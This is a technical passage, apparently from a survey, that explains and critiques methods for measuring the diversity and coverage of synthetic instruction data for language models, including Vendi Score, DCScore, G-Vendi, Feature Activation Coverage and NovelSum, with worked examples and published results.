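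In the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third as much computation as training on it, although the developer can reuse the result and a smaller model may be able to do the rewriting. Rewriting can also lose information. In an experiment with invented company records, a student model trained on the raw data answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of those about private ones. A student trained on the rewritten data answered 25% and 0%, respectively.

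Generators can also use real text as background for new requests. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the SynthQuestions dataset this way in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*. They selected 29,000 demanding requests from existing conversation datasets. For each one, they found a related web page and had a model imagine who would ask the question and why. The resulting sets of page, user and request served as examples for the reverse process, in which a model read a new web page, invented a user with a motive and wrote that user's request. For instance, the model read a page about genetic tests for thyroid samples and invented a medical researcher who wanted to design a better diagnostic tool.

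The web page mainly adds variety of subject, while the invented user gives the request a purpose. The method needs only modest resources because a small Llama model can create the situations and web pages are plentiful. The final dataset has a million requests and scored higher on diversity than the other generated datasets it was compared with.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues also tested whether grounding produces a better student, using 100,000 requests for each version.

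| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in web pages, including math and code pages | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| Grounded in general web pages only | 15.50 | 50.34 |
| No grounding, similar example requests in each prompt | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| No grounding, random example requests in each prompt | 10.64 | 43.77 |

Grounding in general web pages added nearly 5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5 to 7 points on math. The other 8 points on math came from adding pages about math and code, which changes the subject matter more than the diversity. The ungrounded requests came from a larger Llama model, so a stronger generator doesn't explain the gain. The difficulty filter might explain part of the gain. The team scored the grounded requests on seven criteria, dropped those that met fewer than three and favoured the highest scorers in each topic. That filter also moves the data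 away from the short, casual requests that many people send to chatbots.

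## Measuring diversity and coverage from text and embeddings

Researchers usually compare generated datasets by scoring their words or their embeddings. These scores measure different things and can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders.

In a second version of the earlier example, the developer has the same list of ten types of situation in which an assistant should raise a concern before acting, but the generator writes only four prompts: "Delete the only backup tonight" twice, and "Email this patient's diagnosis to her boss" twice. The hypothetical embedding model gives identical prompts a similarity of 1 and the two different prompts a similarity of 0.

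### Counting repeated words

The simplest score is

distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences).

The example has 12 different words out of 24, so distinct-1 is 0.5. Some papers add the distinct-n values for n from 1 to 4, which gives a score of up to 4. Scores from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

Distinct-n depends heavily on sample size, because the total word count grows faster than the number of distinct words. With four copies of each prompt instead of two, distinct-1 would fall to 0.25, even though the mix of requests would be the same.

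Self-BLEU compares each text with the others. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is high when a text shares many short word sequences with one or more reference texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(s, all the other texts),

where the sum runs over all N texts s, and a lower score means more diversity. Every prompt in the example has an exact copy among the others, so self-BLEU is 1, the same as for four copies of a single prompt. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, instead describe comparing the texts in pairs, which would give an average of 1/3. Either way, the work grows with the square of the number of texts. For about 50,000 instructions, they estimated that self-BLEU and similar scores would take 48 to 800 hours.

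The compression ratio, which is much faster to compute, is the size of the combined text divided by its size after compression, usually with gzip. A higher ratio means more repetition. Chaudhary (2025), in *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data*, got a ratio of 16.3 for one "Call an Uber" followed by 100 copies of "Play the music". Even varied text scores above 1, because ordinary English also compresses. Gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, so it can miss copies that are far apart. Reordering a dataset can therefore change its score.

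All three measures miss paraphrases. Chaudhary's example is "Play the music" and "Start a song", which mean much the same but share no words.

Longer texts also tend to look more repetitive. Shaib and colleagues found a compression ratio of 2.62 for news articles averaging 452 words, but 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. When they cut the texts to equal lengths, the difference almost disappeared. Their compression ratios for five instruction datasets show that length can even change which dataset looks most varied.

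| Dataset | Full length | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| OpenAssistant | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| Alpaca | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 4.19 | 6.04 |

Dolly looks the most varied at full length but ranks third after truncation, behind OpenAssistant and Super-NaturalInstructions. However, truncating to a fixed length can exclude short texts. *SPA* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts from rewritten articles, discards texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. Applied to user prompts, that rule would discard most short requests.

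### Averaging the distance between embeddings

Embeddings can detect paraphrases. The usual score is

mean pairwise cosine distance = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs).

Two of the example's six pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other four have a similarity of 0, so the mean similarity is 1/3 and the mean distance is 2/3. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a version that also compares each item with itself, which gives 0.5.

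Average distance can be high even when a dataset contains clusters of duplicates. In Friedman and Dieng's tests, one molecule generator ranked among the most diverse by this measure even though it produced many exact copies, because molecules from different clusters had little in common.

The average also rises more slowly as variety grows. If a dataset consists of k equally large groups of identical prompts, and the groups are unrelated, the average including self-comparisons is 1 − 1/k. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995.

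This makes small differences between large datasets hard to interpret. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce WebR, which turns web pages into instructions and responses. They measured the mean distance among 10,000 instructions from each dataset and trained Llama 3 8B on the full datasets. The last column shows the average score on four instruction-following tests.

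| Dataset | Mean distance | Model that wrote the responses | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.93 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 23.03 |
| WebR-Pro | 0.93 | GPT-4o-mini | 33.58 |
| Magpie | 0.92 | Llama 3 70B | 24.15 |
| WebR-Basic | 0.91 | Llama 3 70B | 28.17 |

The team takes these figures as evidence that WebR-Pro is as diverse as WildChat's real conversations and more diverse than Magpie. But 10,000 instructions make about 50 million pairs, most of them on unrelated subjects, so the average mainly reflects how similar the embedding model rates unrelated text. Suppose a sample scoring 0.93 contained ten copies of each of 1,000 instructions instead of 10,000 different ones. Only nine of each instruction's 9,999 comparisons would be with copies of itself, so the score would fall by less than 0.001. As in the Artificial Hivemind dispute, the score means little without a suitable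 baseline.

The scores also don't explain the students' results. WebR-Basic has a lower mean distance than Magpie but produced a better student, although the same model wrote the responses for both. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same Magpie prompts instead, the student's average rose from 24.15 to 29.95.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's alternative estimates how many completely different items would be as diverse as the dataset. It starts with a table K of similarities between all n items, including each item's similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1. Then

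Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

When a dataset consists of unrelated groups of identical items, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the dataset. In the example, these are 1/2 and 1/2, so the score is e^(ln 2) = 2. Adding more copies in the same proportions doesn't change the score. This is the effective number used earlier for types of situation, but computing it here doesn't require a list of types.

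*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores with different sensitivity to rare items. For an order q other than 1, the score is (Σ λ^q)^(1/(1−q)), and the original score is the limit as q approaches 1. A dataset with 910 copies of one prompt and ten copies each of nine unrelated ones scores 8.2 at order 0.1, 1.6 at order 1 and 1.1 at infinite order. Low orders are therefore more useful for checking whether rare items are present, and infinite order for detecting heavy duplication.

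The score depends on the embedding model. Four unrelated prompts should score 4, but if the model gives every pair a similarity of 0.15, which is typical for unrelated text, they score 3.88. With cosine similarity, the score can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding. Jiang, Wang and colleagues used a 768-dimensional model, so their limit is 768, even for a million different prompts. That model also truncates text to 384 tokens by default, so the later turns of a long conversation don't affect the score.

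Embeddings may also separate topics better than intentions. Requests to reset one's own password and to reset a colleague's may have similar embeddings even though they call for different responses. G-Vendi and Feature Activation Coverage use signals from inside a model instead of ordinary text embeddings.

The reliability of a Vendi score also depends on sample size. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) notes that researchers often use fewer than 10,000 items because larger samples require too much computation. That is enough for a stable estimate when the similarity function has a limited number of dimensions, as cosine similarity between embeddings does. With a Gaussian similarity function, which has no such limit, the scores did not stabilize in the paper's tests.

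### DCScore

DCScore treats each text as its own category and asks how reliably a classifier could match it to itself. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, define it as

DCScore = Σ_i [exp(K_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(K_ij/τ)],

where K_ij is the similarity between texts i and j, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Each term is the probability of matching a text to itself.

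With cosine similarity and τ = 1, the paper's stated settings, DCScore doesn't behave like the effective number the paper describes, which would run from 1 for identical texts to n for completely different ones. Each term in the example is e/(2e + 2), or about 0.37, so the total is 1.46 instead of 2. Four unrelated prompts score 1.90 instead of 4. The score approaches 2 and 4 only as τ approaches zero, but in the paper's tests, low values of τ weakened the score's agreement with the generator's temperature and sometimes reversed it.

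The stated settings also can't produce the published scores. Under those settings, ten unrelated texts would score about 2.3, but the paper reports scores near 10 for batches of ten. Chaudhary's code also averages the terms instead of adding them. DCScores from different sources are therefore comparable only if the settings and code match.

DCScore's main advantage is speed with similarity functions other than the plain product of embeddings. With a Gaussian function and 64,000 texts, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi Score took 449. With the plain product, the Vendi Score was faster, taking 76 seconds compared with 112 for DCScore.

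### Comparing the data with a reference

None of the scores so far depends on the developer's target. If we replace the four prompts with "Write a haiku about moss", "Explain castling in chess", "Convert ten miles to kilometers" and "Recommend some Brazilian jazz", and assume that these are completely unrelated to one another, the Vendi Score rises from 2 to 4. But none of the new prompts gives the assistant a reason to raise a concern. Friedman and Dieng note that even random noise can get a high score.

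To measure coverage, the developer needs a reference. If the reference is the list of ten types, coverage is again the share of types, or taxonomy leaves, that the dataset reaches. Suppose the developer instead uses everyday chatbot requests, which fall into 20 topics. These topics include poetry, games, unit conversion and music, but neither of the situations in the first dataset.

| Measure | Two identical pairs | Four unrelated prompts |
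|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 1 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.67 | 1 |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 4 |
| DCScore with τ = 1 | 1.46 | 1.90 |
| Share of the ten target types | 20% | 0% |
| Share of the 20 everyday topics | 0% | 20% |

Changing the reference reverses the result. Everyday conversations are a reasonable reference for a general assistant, but a dataset could match them closely and still contain almost no cases where the assistant should raise a concern.

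As in the earlier counts of types, a dataset can cover every category and still have low diversity. In one of Friedman and Dieng's tests, two image generators both covered all 1,000 categories, but their Vendi Scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the original images.

Nearest-neighbour measures replace the list of categories with a set of reference texts. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) lists several as measures of diversity, which it defines as covering the full variability of real data (called coverage here). In the survey's example, a poor generator of intensive-care records might produce only average patients and leave out young adults with unusual combinations of illnesses.

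Nearest-neighbour recall draws a ball around each generated item, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of reference items that fall inside at least one ball. Nearest-neighbour coverage draws a ball around each reference item, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest reference neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated item.

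This difference affects recall in the example. Suppose the reference set contains real requests, with several similar ones for each of the ten target types, and k is 1. Each irrelevant prompt is at a distance of 1 from the others, so its ball has a radius of 1. The reference requests are unrelated to it, so they are also at a distance of 1. They lie on the edge of the ball and count as covered, which makes recall 100%. In the two identical pairs, each prompt's nearest neighbour is its own copy, so its ball has a radius of zero and recall is 0% unless a reference request is an exact match.

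Nearest-neighbour coverage gives the irrelevant prompts 0% and the identical pairs up to 20%. The problem with recall is milder in large datasets with a higher k, but outliers can still inflate recall and duplicates can still reduce it. Nearest-neighbour coverage also depends on the size of both sets. Adding generated items cannot lower it, while a larger reference set usually makes the balls smaller, so generated items are less likely to fall inside them.

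MAUVE compares the distribution of generated text with that of a reference, usually human writing. It clusters the embeddings of both sets and calculates the share of each set that falls in each cluster. It then mixes the two cluster distributions in varying proportions and measures the KL divergence of each distribution from the mixtures. These divergences form a curve, and the area under it is near 0 when the sets hardly overlap and 1 when their cluster shares match.

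MAUVE combines two problems in one score, which falls when the generated data leaves out reference material and when it adds other material. The score also falls when a developer deliberately generates extra examples of rare emergencies, because their share of the data no longer matches the reference. MAUVE is therefore better suited to checking whether data resembles real use than whether it includes enough rare cases.

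### What DCScore's validation tested

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues validated DCScore mainly by checking whether it rises with the generator's temperature. Two Llama 2 models wrote movie reviews and story endings at 21 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The rank correlation between DCScore and temperature, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0.978 to 0.997 across the eight combinations of model, task and prompting method. It stayed above 0.96 with three other embedding models.

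The simpler scores did almost as well. Correlations were 0.982 to 0.996 for the Vendi Score and 0.970 to 0.994 for distinct-5, which only counts repeated five-word sequences. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer one score over another.

Three people also compared pairs of small datasets generated at six temperatures and judged which was more diverse. Their rankings had average correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 with DCScore. The correlations for GPT-4's judgments were less consistent, ranging from 0.61 to 0.91. The raters tended to ignore identical openings and judge what followed, whereas the repeated text lowered DCScore.

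These results show that both DCScore and people can detect differences caused by sampling temperature, but not that those differences help a student. In the BARE experiments, a higher temperature made code examples more varied but made the student less accurate. People can also correctly judge that four prompts are different without knowing whether they suit the target.

In a small test, the team trained student classifiers to recognize positive and negative movie reviews, using datasets generated at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Without examples in the generator's prompt, DCScore rose from 482 to 2,082 across these temperatures, and accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.4%. With examples in the prompt, the most diverse dataset produced the best classifier only after longer training. The test reviews came from the same generated datasets, so the experiment didn't measure performance on real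 reviews. Three temperatures are also too few to establish a general relationship between diversity and accuracy. That would require comparing students trained on many datasets, as work on the diversity score NovelSum does.

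## Measuring gaps inside the model and generating data to fill them

Diversity scores based on words or embeddings may count two problems as varied when they have the same structure and only their stories differ, even though a student that can solve one learns little from the other. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an example of such a pair from GSM8K and MATH. One problem asks what percentage of a girl's spools of thread are blue, and the other asks what percentage of a different girl's socks are red. These scores can also miss real differences, as in the earlier example of the two password resets. Model-based measures try to avoid both mistakes by comparing what happens inside a model when it processes each example.

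### Comparing what examples teach

An example's loss gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that describes how the model's error, or loss, on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known approximation that training on an example z reduces the loss on another example z′ by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients, ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′). Two examples whose gradients point the same way therefore have much the same effect on the model, whatever their subjects.

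Their diversity score, G-Vendi, takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each example's response with a small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, without training it further.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. Compress it from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products.
4. Calculate the Vendi Score as for text embeddings, but with these dot products as the similarities.

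Suppose the thread and sock problems have an embedding similarity of 0.2 and a gradient similarity of 0.9. The ordinary Vendi Score for the pair is 1.96, or almost two separate items, while G-Vendi is 1.22. The paper calls G-Vendi unbounded, but with 1,024 dimensions it can't exceed 1,024.

To test the score, Jung and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model generate 1.5 million examples each for math and natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 300 subsets with different levels of diversity, at fixed sizes from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and trained a small student model on each. They tested the students on seven benchmarks per task, none of which had supplied seed examples. The table shows rank correlations between each diversity measure and performance on these benchmarks.

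| Measure | Math | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of the skills a language model lists for each problem | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi Score with text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |

On out-of-distribution tests, a diverse set of 10,000 math examples often produced a better student than a less diverse set of 100,000. On test questions from the same sources as the seeds, size mattered more. The design is strong because each task's subsets came from one generator and one pipeline, so their quality should have varied little. However, the out-of-distribution tests still covered math or NLI, a much smaller shift than from chat to agentic work with tools.

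In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues generated one dataset from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The personas mostly changed the stories around the problems. With 10,000 examples from each, the first dataset gave a relative score of 54.8 on the unseen benchmarks and the second gave 38.2. G-Vendi also ranked the first dataset higher (63.2 against 51.9), while the embedding-based Vendi Score ranked the second higher (24.5 against 22.0).

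### Generating for sparse regions

Prismatic Synthesis uses the same gradients to decide which new examples to keep. It groups the examples in its pool into clusters by gradient, with one cluster for every 100 examples. It then prompts a generator with five examples from the pool to write new ones. It computes the new examples' gradients and keeps only those that fall in the half of the clusters with the fewest examples. It adds these to the pool and repeats the process.

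A wrong answer can also have an unusual gradient, so favoring sparse clusters could add errors to the dataset. For math, the pipeline has a second model solve each new problem three times and drops the problem unless at least two answers agree. This catches random mistakes better than mistakes the model makes every time.

The math version grew from 94,000 examples to about a million. PrismMath-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them, averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 72.8%, although the generator of its training data was about 20 times as large as the one used for PrismMath-7B. Jung and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on six of the seven benchmarks, but in their results PrismMath-7B beat DeepSeek's model on six and ranked first on only four. For NLI, a model trained on their 515,000 generated examples averaged 74.3% on eight benchmarks,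 compared with 66.2% for training on the best mixture of existing datasets.

These comparisons differ in their generators and filters as well as their selection methods. A smaller experiment isolates the selection step better. Ordinary prompting with examples stopped improving the student somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 samples. Persona prompting did best below 5,000 samples but leveled off at about the same performance as ordinary prompting. Prismatic Synthesis was still improving the student at 100,000 samples.

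None of this work involved refusals or judgment. If an assistant gives nearly the same refusal to many different requests, their gradients may be similar, and G-Vendi would be low even though the prompts vary. A low score could usefully warn of repetitive responses, but a developer might misread it as a shortage of topics. G-Vendi also doesn't compare the data with a target, so it can't distinguish sparse regions that the generator overlooked from those that nobody needs.

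### Listing features the data should activate

Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) adds a target, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) build in *Less is Enough* from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector of several thousand numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild this vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Their SAE has 65,536 features, of which at most 20 can be active for any one token.

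Researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it most. One of Li and colleagues' features responded to questions about which banks or houses to rob, and another to the word "According". Li and colleagues had tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so they used GPT-4o-mini to summarize each one and judge whether it was relevant to the task.

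They then ran an anchor dataset, which stands in for the target, through the model. A feature counts as present if its activation exceeds a threshold anywhere in at least one text. If A is the set of relevant features present in the anchor data and B is the set present in the generated data, then

FAC = |B| / |A|, and the missing features are those in A but not in B.

Suppose the anchor data activates 100 relevant features and the generated data activates 70 of them. FAC is 70%, and 30 features are missing. For each missing feature, the generator writes a few candidate texts from the feature's description. The SAE scores them, and the texts with the strongest and weakest activation form a contrastive pair. The generator then writes more texts, using the pair as an example of what to do and what to avoid. An activation filter discards texts that don't activate the feature above the threshold,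 and the system keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. If this works for 24 of the 30 features, FAC rises to 94%.

In a test on detecting toxic requests, the contrastive pairs raised coverage from 69.6% to 81.8%. The second figure matches 175 of the 214 missing features, so the reported figures appear to be the share of missing features that the new data activated, which is not quite what the definition suggests. Calculated that way, the example would score 80% rather than 94%.

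The formula also has a small flaw, because B can include relevant features that the anchor data never activated. If B included ten such features, the original dataset in the example would score 80% while still missing the same 30 features. Counting only the features that A and B share would fix this.

### The error bound

Li and colleagues justify the method with an upper limit on the difference between the student's average loss on the target distribution D and its loss on the generated training set S:

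error ≤ 2C · TV(D, D_gen) + |R_gen − R_S|.

The first term is the distribution gap. TV is the total variation distance between the target distribution and D_gen, the distribution that the generated data comes from. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. C is the largest possible loss. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and the generator never writes a kind of request that makes up 10% of real requests, the first term is at least 0.2. The second term is the sampling error, the difference between the expected loss on D_gen and the loss on the finite dataset.

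The bound assumes that the loss has a maximum and that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution. Li and colleagues later note that language-model losses often have no maximum, and for the sampling error they switch to a weaker assumption about how rare very large losses are. Their pipeline also chooses samples feature by feature, which fits poorly with the assumption of independent draws.

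The link between the bound and FAC is looser still. Total variation depends on how common each kind of text is, while FAC only measures whether a feature appears at all. If 10% of real requests activate a feature but only 0.1% of generated ones do, FAC counts the feature as covered, but the total variation distance is still at least 0.099. Two datasets can also activate the same features with quite different texts. The derivation has a separate term for this mismatch, which the method doesn't directly optimize. So the bound explains why missing material can increase error, but a rise in FAC doesn't guarantee a lower error.

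### What the added data did for students

The evidence for FAC is therefore mainly experimental. Across datasets from different generation methods, its correlation with the student's score was 0.95 on toxicity detection and between 0.72 and 0.88 on the other tasks. The paper compares only eight generation methods, so these correlations probably rest on few datasets. In the sycophancy test, only five features were missing, so there were six possible levels of coverage.

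A comparison with other ways of choosing targets is more informative. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier ranks toxic requests above harmless ones. Random ranking would score about 7%.

| What the generated data targeted | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| No generated data | 39.0% |
| Sparse clusters of the model's ordinary activations | 45.6% |
| Randomly chosen SAE features | 50.6% |
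| Missing features judged relevant to toxicity | 62.6% |

The 12-point gain over random features can't be credited entirely to filling gaps, because many random features have nothing to do with toxicity. The lead over the best competing method was only 3.8 points, and both methods' scores had standard deviations of about 4 points. When Li and colleagues trained only the student's final classification layer, the score was 49.1%, still about 4 points above the best alternative. In that setting, targeting a larger share of the missing features produced higher scores, even when the dataset was kept at 200 samples.

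Li and colleagues report that a Llama 3 model trained on 2,000 of their generated samples had a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, comparable to that of a model trained on 300,000 Magpie samples. The Magpie figure comes from the Magpie paper, so this was not a controlled comparison. When Li and colleagues used only 2,000 Magpie samples, the win rate was 6.7%, compared with 21.3% for their own data.

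AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one it wrote. A model can do well by adopting a style the judge scores highly, which may take far fewer than 300,000 examples. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model learns as much about rare situations from the smaller dataset. The 2,000 samples also depend on a lot of other data, since Li and colleagues trained the SAE on about 711,000 queries and took the list of target features from existing preference datasets.

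Reasoning gains were small, with accuracy on grade-school math rising by 0.3 to 1.5 points across three models. Li and colleagues suggest that features from a single layer may not capture reasoning spread over many layers.

### From safety features to safer behavior

Several of these tests relate to safety, but they mostly measure whether a model can recognize a problem. Li and colleagues tested toxicity detection and also trained reward models to pick the better of two responses. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 51.9%, close to chance, to 75.6%, while the best alternative reached 70.3%. Their sycophancy test measured how strongly altering the model's activations could push it toward or away from sycophantic answers, not how often it flatters people by default. A developer could use a better reward model to train a safer assistant, but the paper doesn't test that step.

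*Qwen-Scope* applies the approach to safety training by identifying target features and generating data from their descriptions. There is good evidence that such features carry relevant information. The Qwen team picked features that were active more often in toxic text than in clean text, then flagged any new text that activated at least one of them. With ten features or fewer and no trained classifier, this rule reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.90 in English.

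However, a model can recognize a harmful request and still respond to it badly. A dataset could activate every safety feature on the list but pair the requests with poor responses, or with refusals that lead the student to reject harmless requests too, as happened in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment. A coverage figure for the prompts would not reveal either problem, so the developer has to test whether the trained model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

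### When the missing region has wrong answers

Ba and colleagues analyze how wrong responses affect the value of coverage. In their linear model, each direction in feature space represents one way in which inputs can vary. Let μ be the amount of information that generated examples add in a direction, relative to the real data. Under some simplifying assumptions, the benefit is proportional to

σ² μ/(1 + μ) − τ² μ/(1 + μ)² − η² (μ/(1 + μ))²,

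where σ² is the random noise in real labels, τ² is the extra noise in generated ones, and η² measures their systematic error. The first term is the value of the new information, and the other two are the costs of the errors.

When σ² = 1, τ² = 0 and η² = 2, the benefit is greatest at μ = 1/3, where it is 0.125. It falls to zero at μ = 1, and at μ = 3 it is −0.375, so the student would be better off without the generated data. With few real examples, even flawed generated data helps, but as more is added, the student increasingly learns the generator's mistake.

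The problem is harder when the real data doesn't cover a direction at all. Ba and colleagues prove that the data then can't be used to distinguish a correct pattern in the generated labels from a systematic error. This is a problem for any method that looks for gaps, because new data seems most valuable in empty regions, where nobody can check it against real examples. For instance, a generator might write hundreds of conversations about an unfamiliar kind of workplace conflict and always have the assistant report it to the wrong person. Coverage would rise, and comparing the conversations with one another wouldn't reveal the error because they would all contain it.

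Training-Aware Target Coverage uses a small probe set of real, labeled examples to estimate which generated examples would help on the target task. It then selects the ones that cover what the existing data lacks. It updates the coverage estimate after each choice, so a second example of the same kind is worth less than the first. Because the method only chooses from a pool, it can't supply situations the generator never wrote. Its language-model tests were on math, where a probe set is easier to label than it is for questions about how an assistant should handle a conflict.

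### Can a developer trust the feature list?

A feature list has some of the same weaknesses as a taxonomy written by a model. A feature can be on the list only if the SAE learned it and the anchor data activates it. If the anchor data contains no conversations in which an agent discovers fraud, a generated dataset can reach 100% FAC without containing any either. The Qwen team found that the features most associated with toxicity overlapped less between distant languages than between closely related ones, so a list built from English text may miss some forms of abuse in other languages.

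Features from another model may help identify what a model lacks. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model, targets from a Llama model's features gave toxicity scores 1.6 to 5.1 points better than targets from Qwen's own features, even though Llama was weaker at the task before training. This suggests that a model's own features are not always the best guide to its gaps, though two models trained on similar web text may still have many of the same gaps.

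The automatic labels are also imperfect. Human reviewers confirmed 84% to 86% of the features that GPT-4o-mini had marked as relevant. They didn't check the features it had rejected, so we don't know how many relevant ones it missed, leaving gaps in the data. When the team deliberately flipped 20% of the labels, the toxicity score fell from 62.6% to 59.7%. When it swapped 20% of the summaries for those of other features, the score fell to 58.9%, level with the best competing method. The method therefore still works with moderate labeling errors, but it can lose its advantage over competing methods.

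The score also depends on what counts as active. The 81.8% coverage on toxicity detection uses a threshold of zero, so any activation in a text counts, however faint. At a threshold of 1, coverage of the same kind of data is 45.8%.

Optimizing the score could weaken it further, because the same SAE is used to choose the gaps, filter the new texts and measure the result. A generator may activate a robbery feature with a stock phrase about robbing a bank, and the filter would keep the text even if it taught the student model little. Li and colleagues raised the toxicity score from 61.1% to 64.2% with a second round, in which they generated data for features still missing after the first. But they ran only two rounds, and the new data activated just 64% of the features it targeted. A developer who runs more rounds could also score the data with a second SAE that wasn't used to generate it. If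 coverage keeps rising on the first SAE but not on the second, the generator is probably producing texts that satisfy the filter without filling real gaps.

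## Whether diversity scores predict training value

Developers usually calculate diversity scores to choose a training dataset, so the scores are useful only if higher-scoring datasets produce better student models. Researchers check this by building many datasets, training a student on each and correlating the scores with the students' results. Published correlations range from below zero to 0.98, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

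### What a fair test requires

The datasets being compared should be the same size, because a larger dataset usually has more variety and also gives the student model more training. Their examples should be about equally correct and difficult. A team can get close to this by drawing every dataset from one pool, or by having one model write all the responses.

A team testing whether a diversity score predicts training value needs to use more than one student model, because data that is new to one model may repeat what another learned in pretraining. The team also needs test data that it didn't use to choose the measure. Many diversity measures have adjustable settings, and a team that tries several settings and reports the best correlation will overstate how well the score works on new datasets.

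How well a diversity score predicts training value also depends on the range of datasets compared. Most embedding-based measures can distinguish 10,000 different examples from 100 examples copied 100 times each, but developers mostly choose between datasets that are all fairly varied. The measure of training value can favor some datasets too. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) uses the student's loss on test examples, which avoids relying on a judge model but favors training data that resembles the test.

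### The NovelSum comparison

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared 11 existing measures with a new one, NovelSum. They pooled about 396,000 conversations from three instruction datasets and selected sets of 10,000 without any quality filter. They chose some sets by favoring examples far from those already selected, some by taking equal numbers from each cluster of embeddings, and some at random. They also sampled from individual datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, and made repetitive sets by copying between one and 5,000 examples until they had 10,000.

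They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and combined its scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B on 25 datasets. The table shows the average of two correlations, one based on the values and one on the rankings.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary range (vocd-D) | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
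| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Closeness of the pool to the selected examples (facility location) | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi Score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Spread within clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Evenness across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Facility location shows why several students are necessary, since it looked useful with Llama and almost useless with Qwen.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the lexical measures failed because most instruction data already uses a wide vocabulary. A more direct reason is that they computed the type-token ratio within each example, using 30 tokens, and then averaged over the dataset, so the result couldn't reflect repetition between examples. Sets made of one example copied 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than the 0.870 for random selections from the pool. A measure that counts repeats across the whole dataset, such as distinct-n,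 would detect the copies, so these results aren't evidence against it.

### How NovelSum works

NovelSum adds up how much each example differs from the others, giving its nearest neighbors the most weight:

NovelSum = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (1/rank_i(j))^α · σ(x_j)^β · d(x_i, x_j).

Here d is the cosine distance between two examples, and rank_i(j) is 1 for the example nearest to x_i, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. The density factor σ(x_j) is 1 divided by the total distance from x_j to its ten nearest neighbors in the original pool. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.5.

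In the earlier dataset of two identical pairs of prompts, each prompt has a copy at distance 0 and two unrelated prompts at distance 1. With the density factor set to 1, the unrelated prompts have weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so each prompt contributes 0.83 to NovelSum. In a set of four unrelated prompts, each would contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83. The copies therefore reduce NovelSum by 55%, but reduce a plain sum of distances by only a third.

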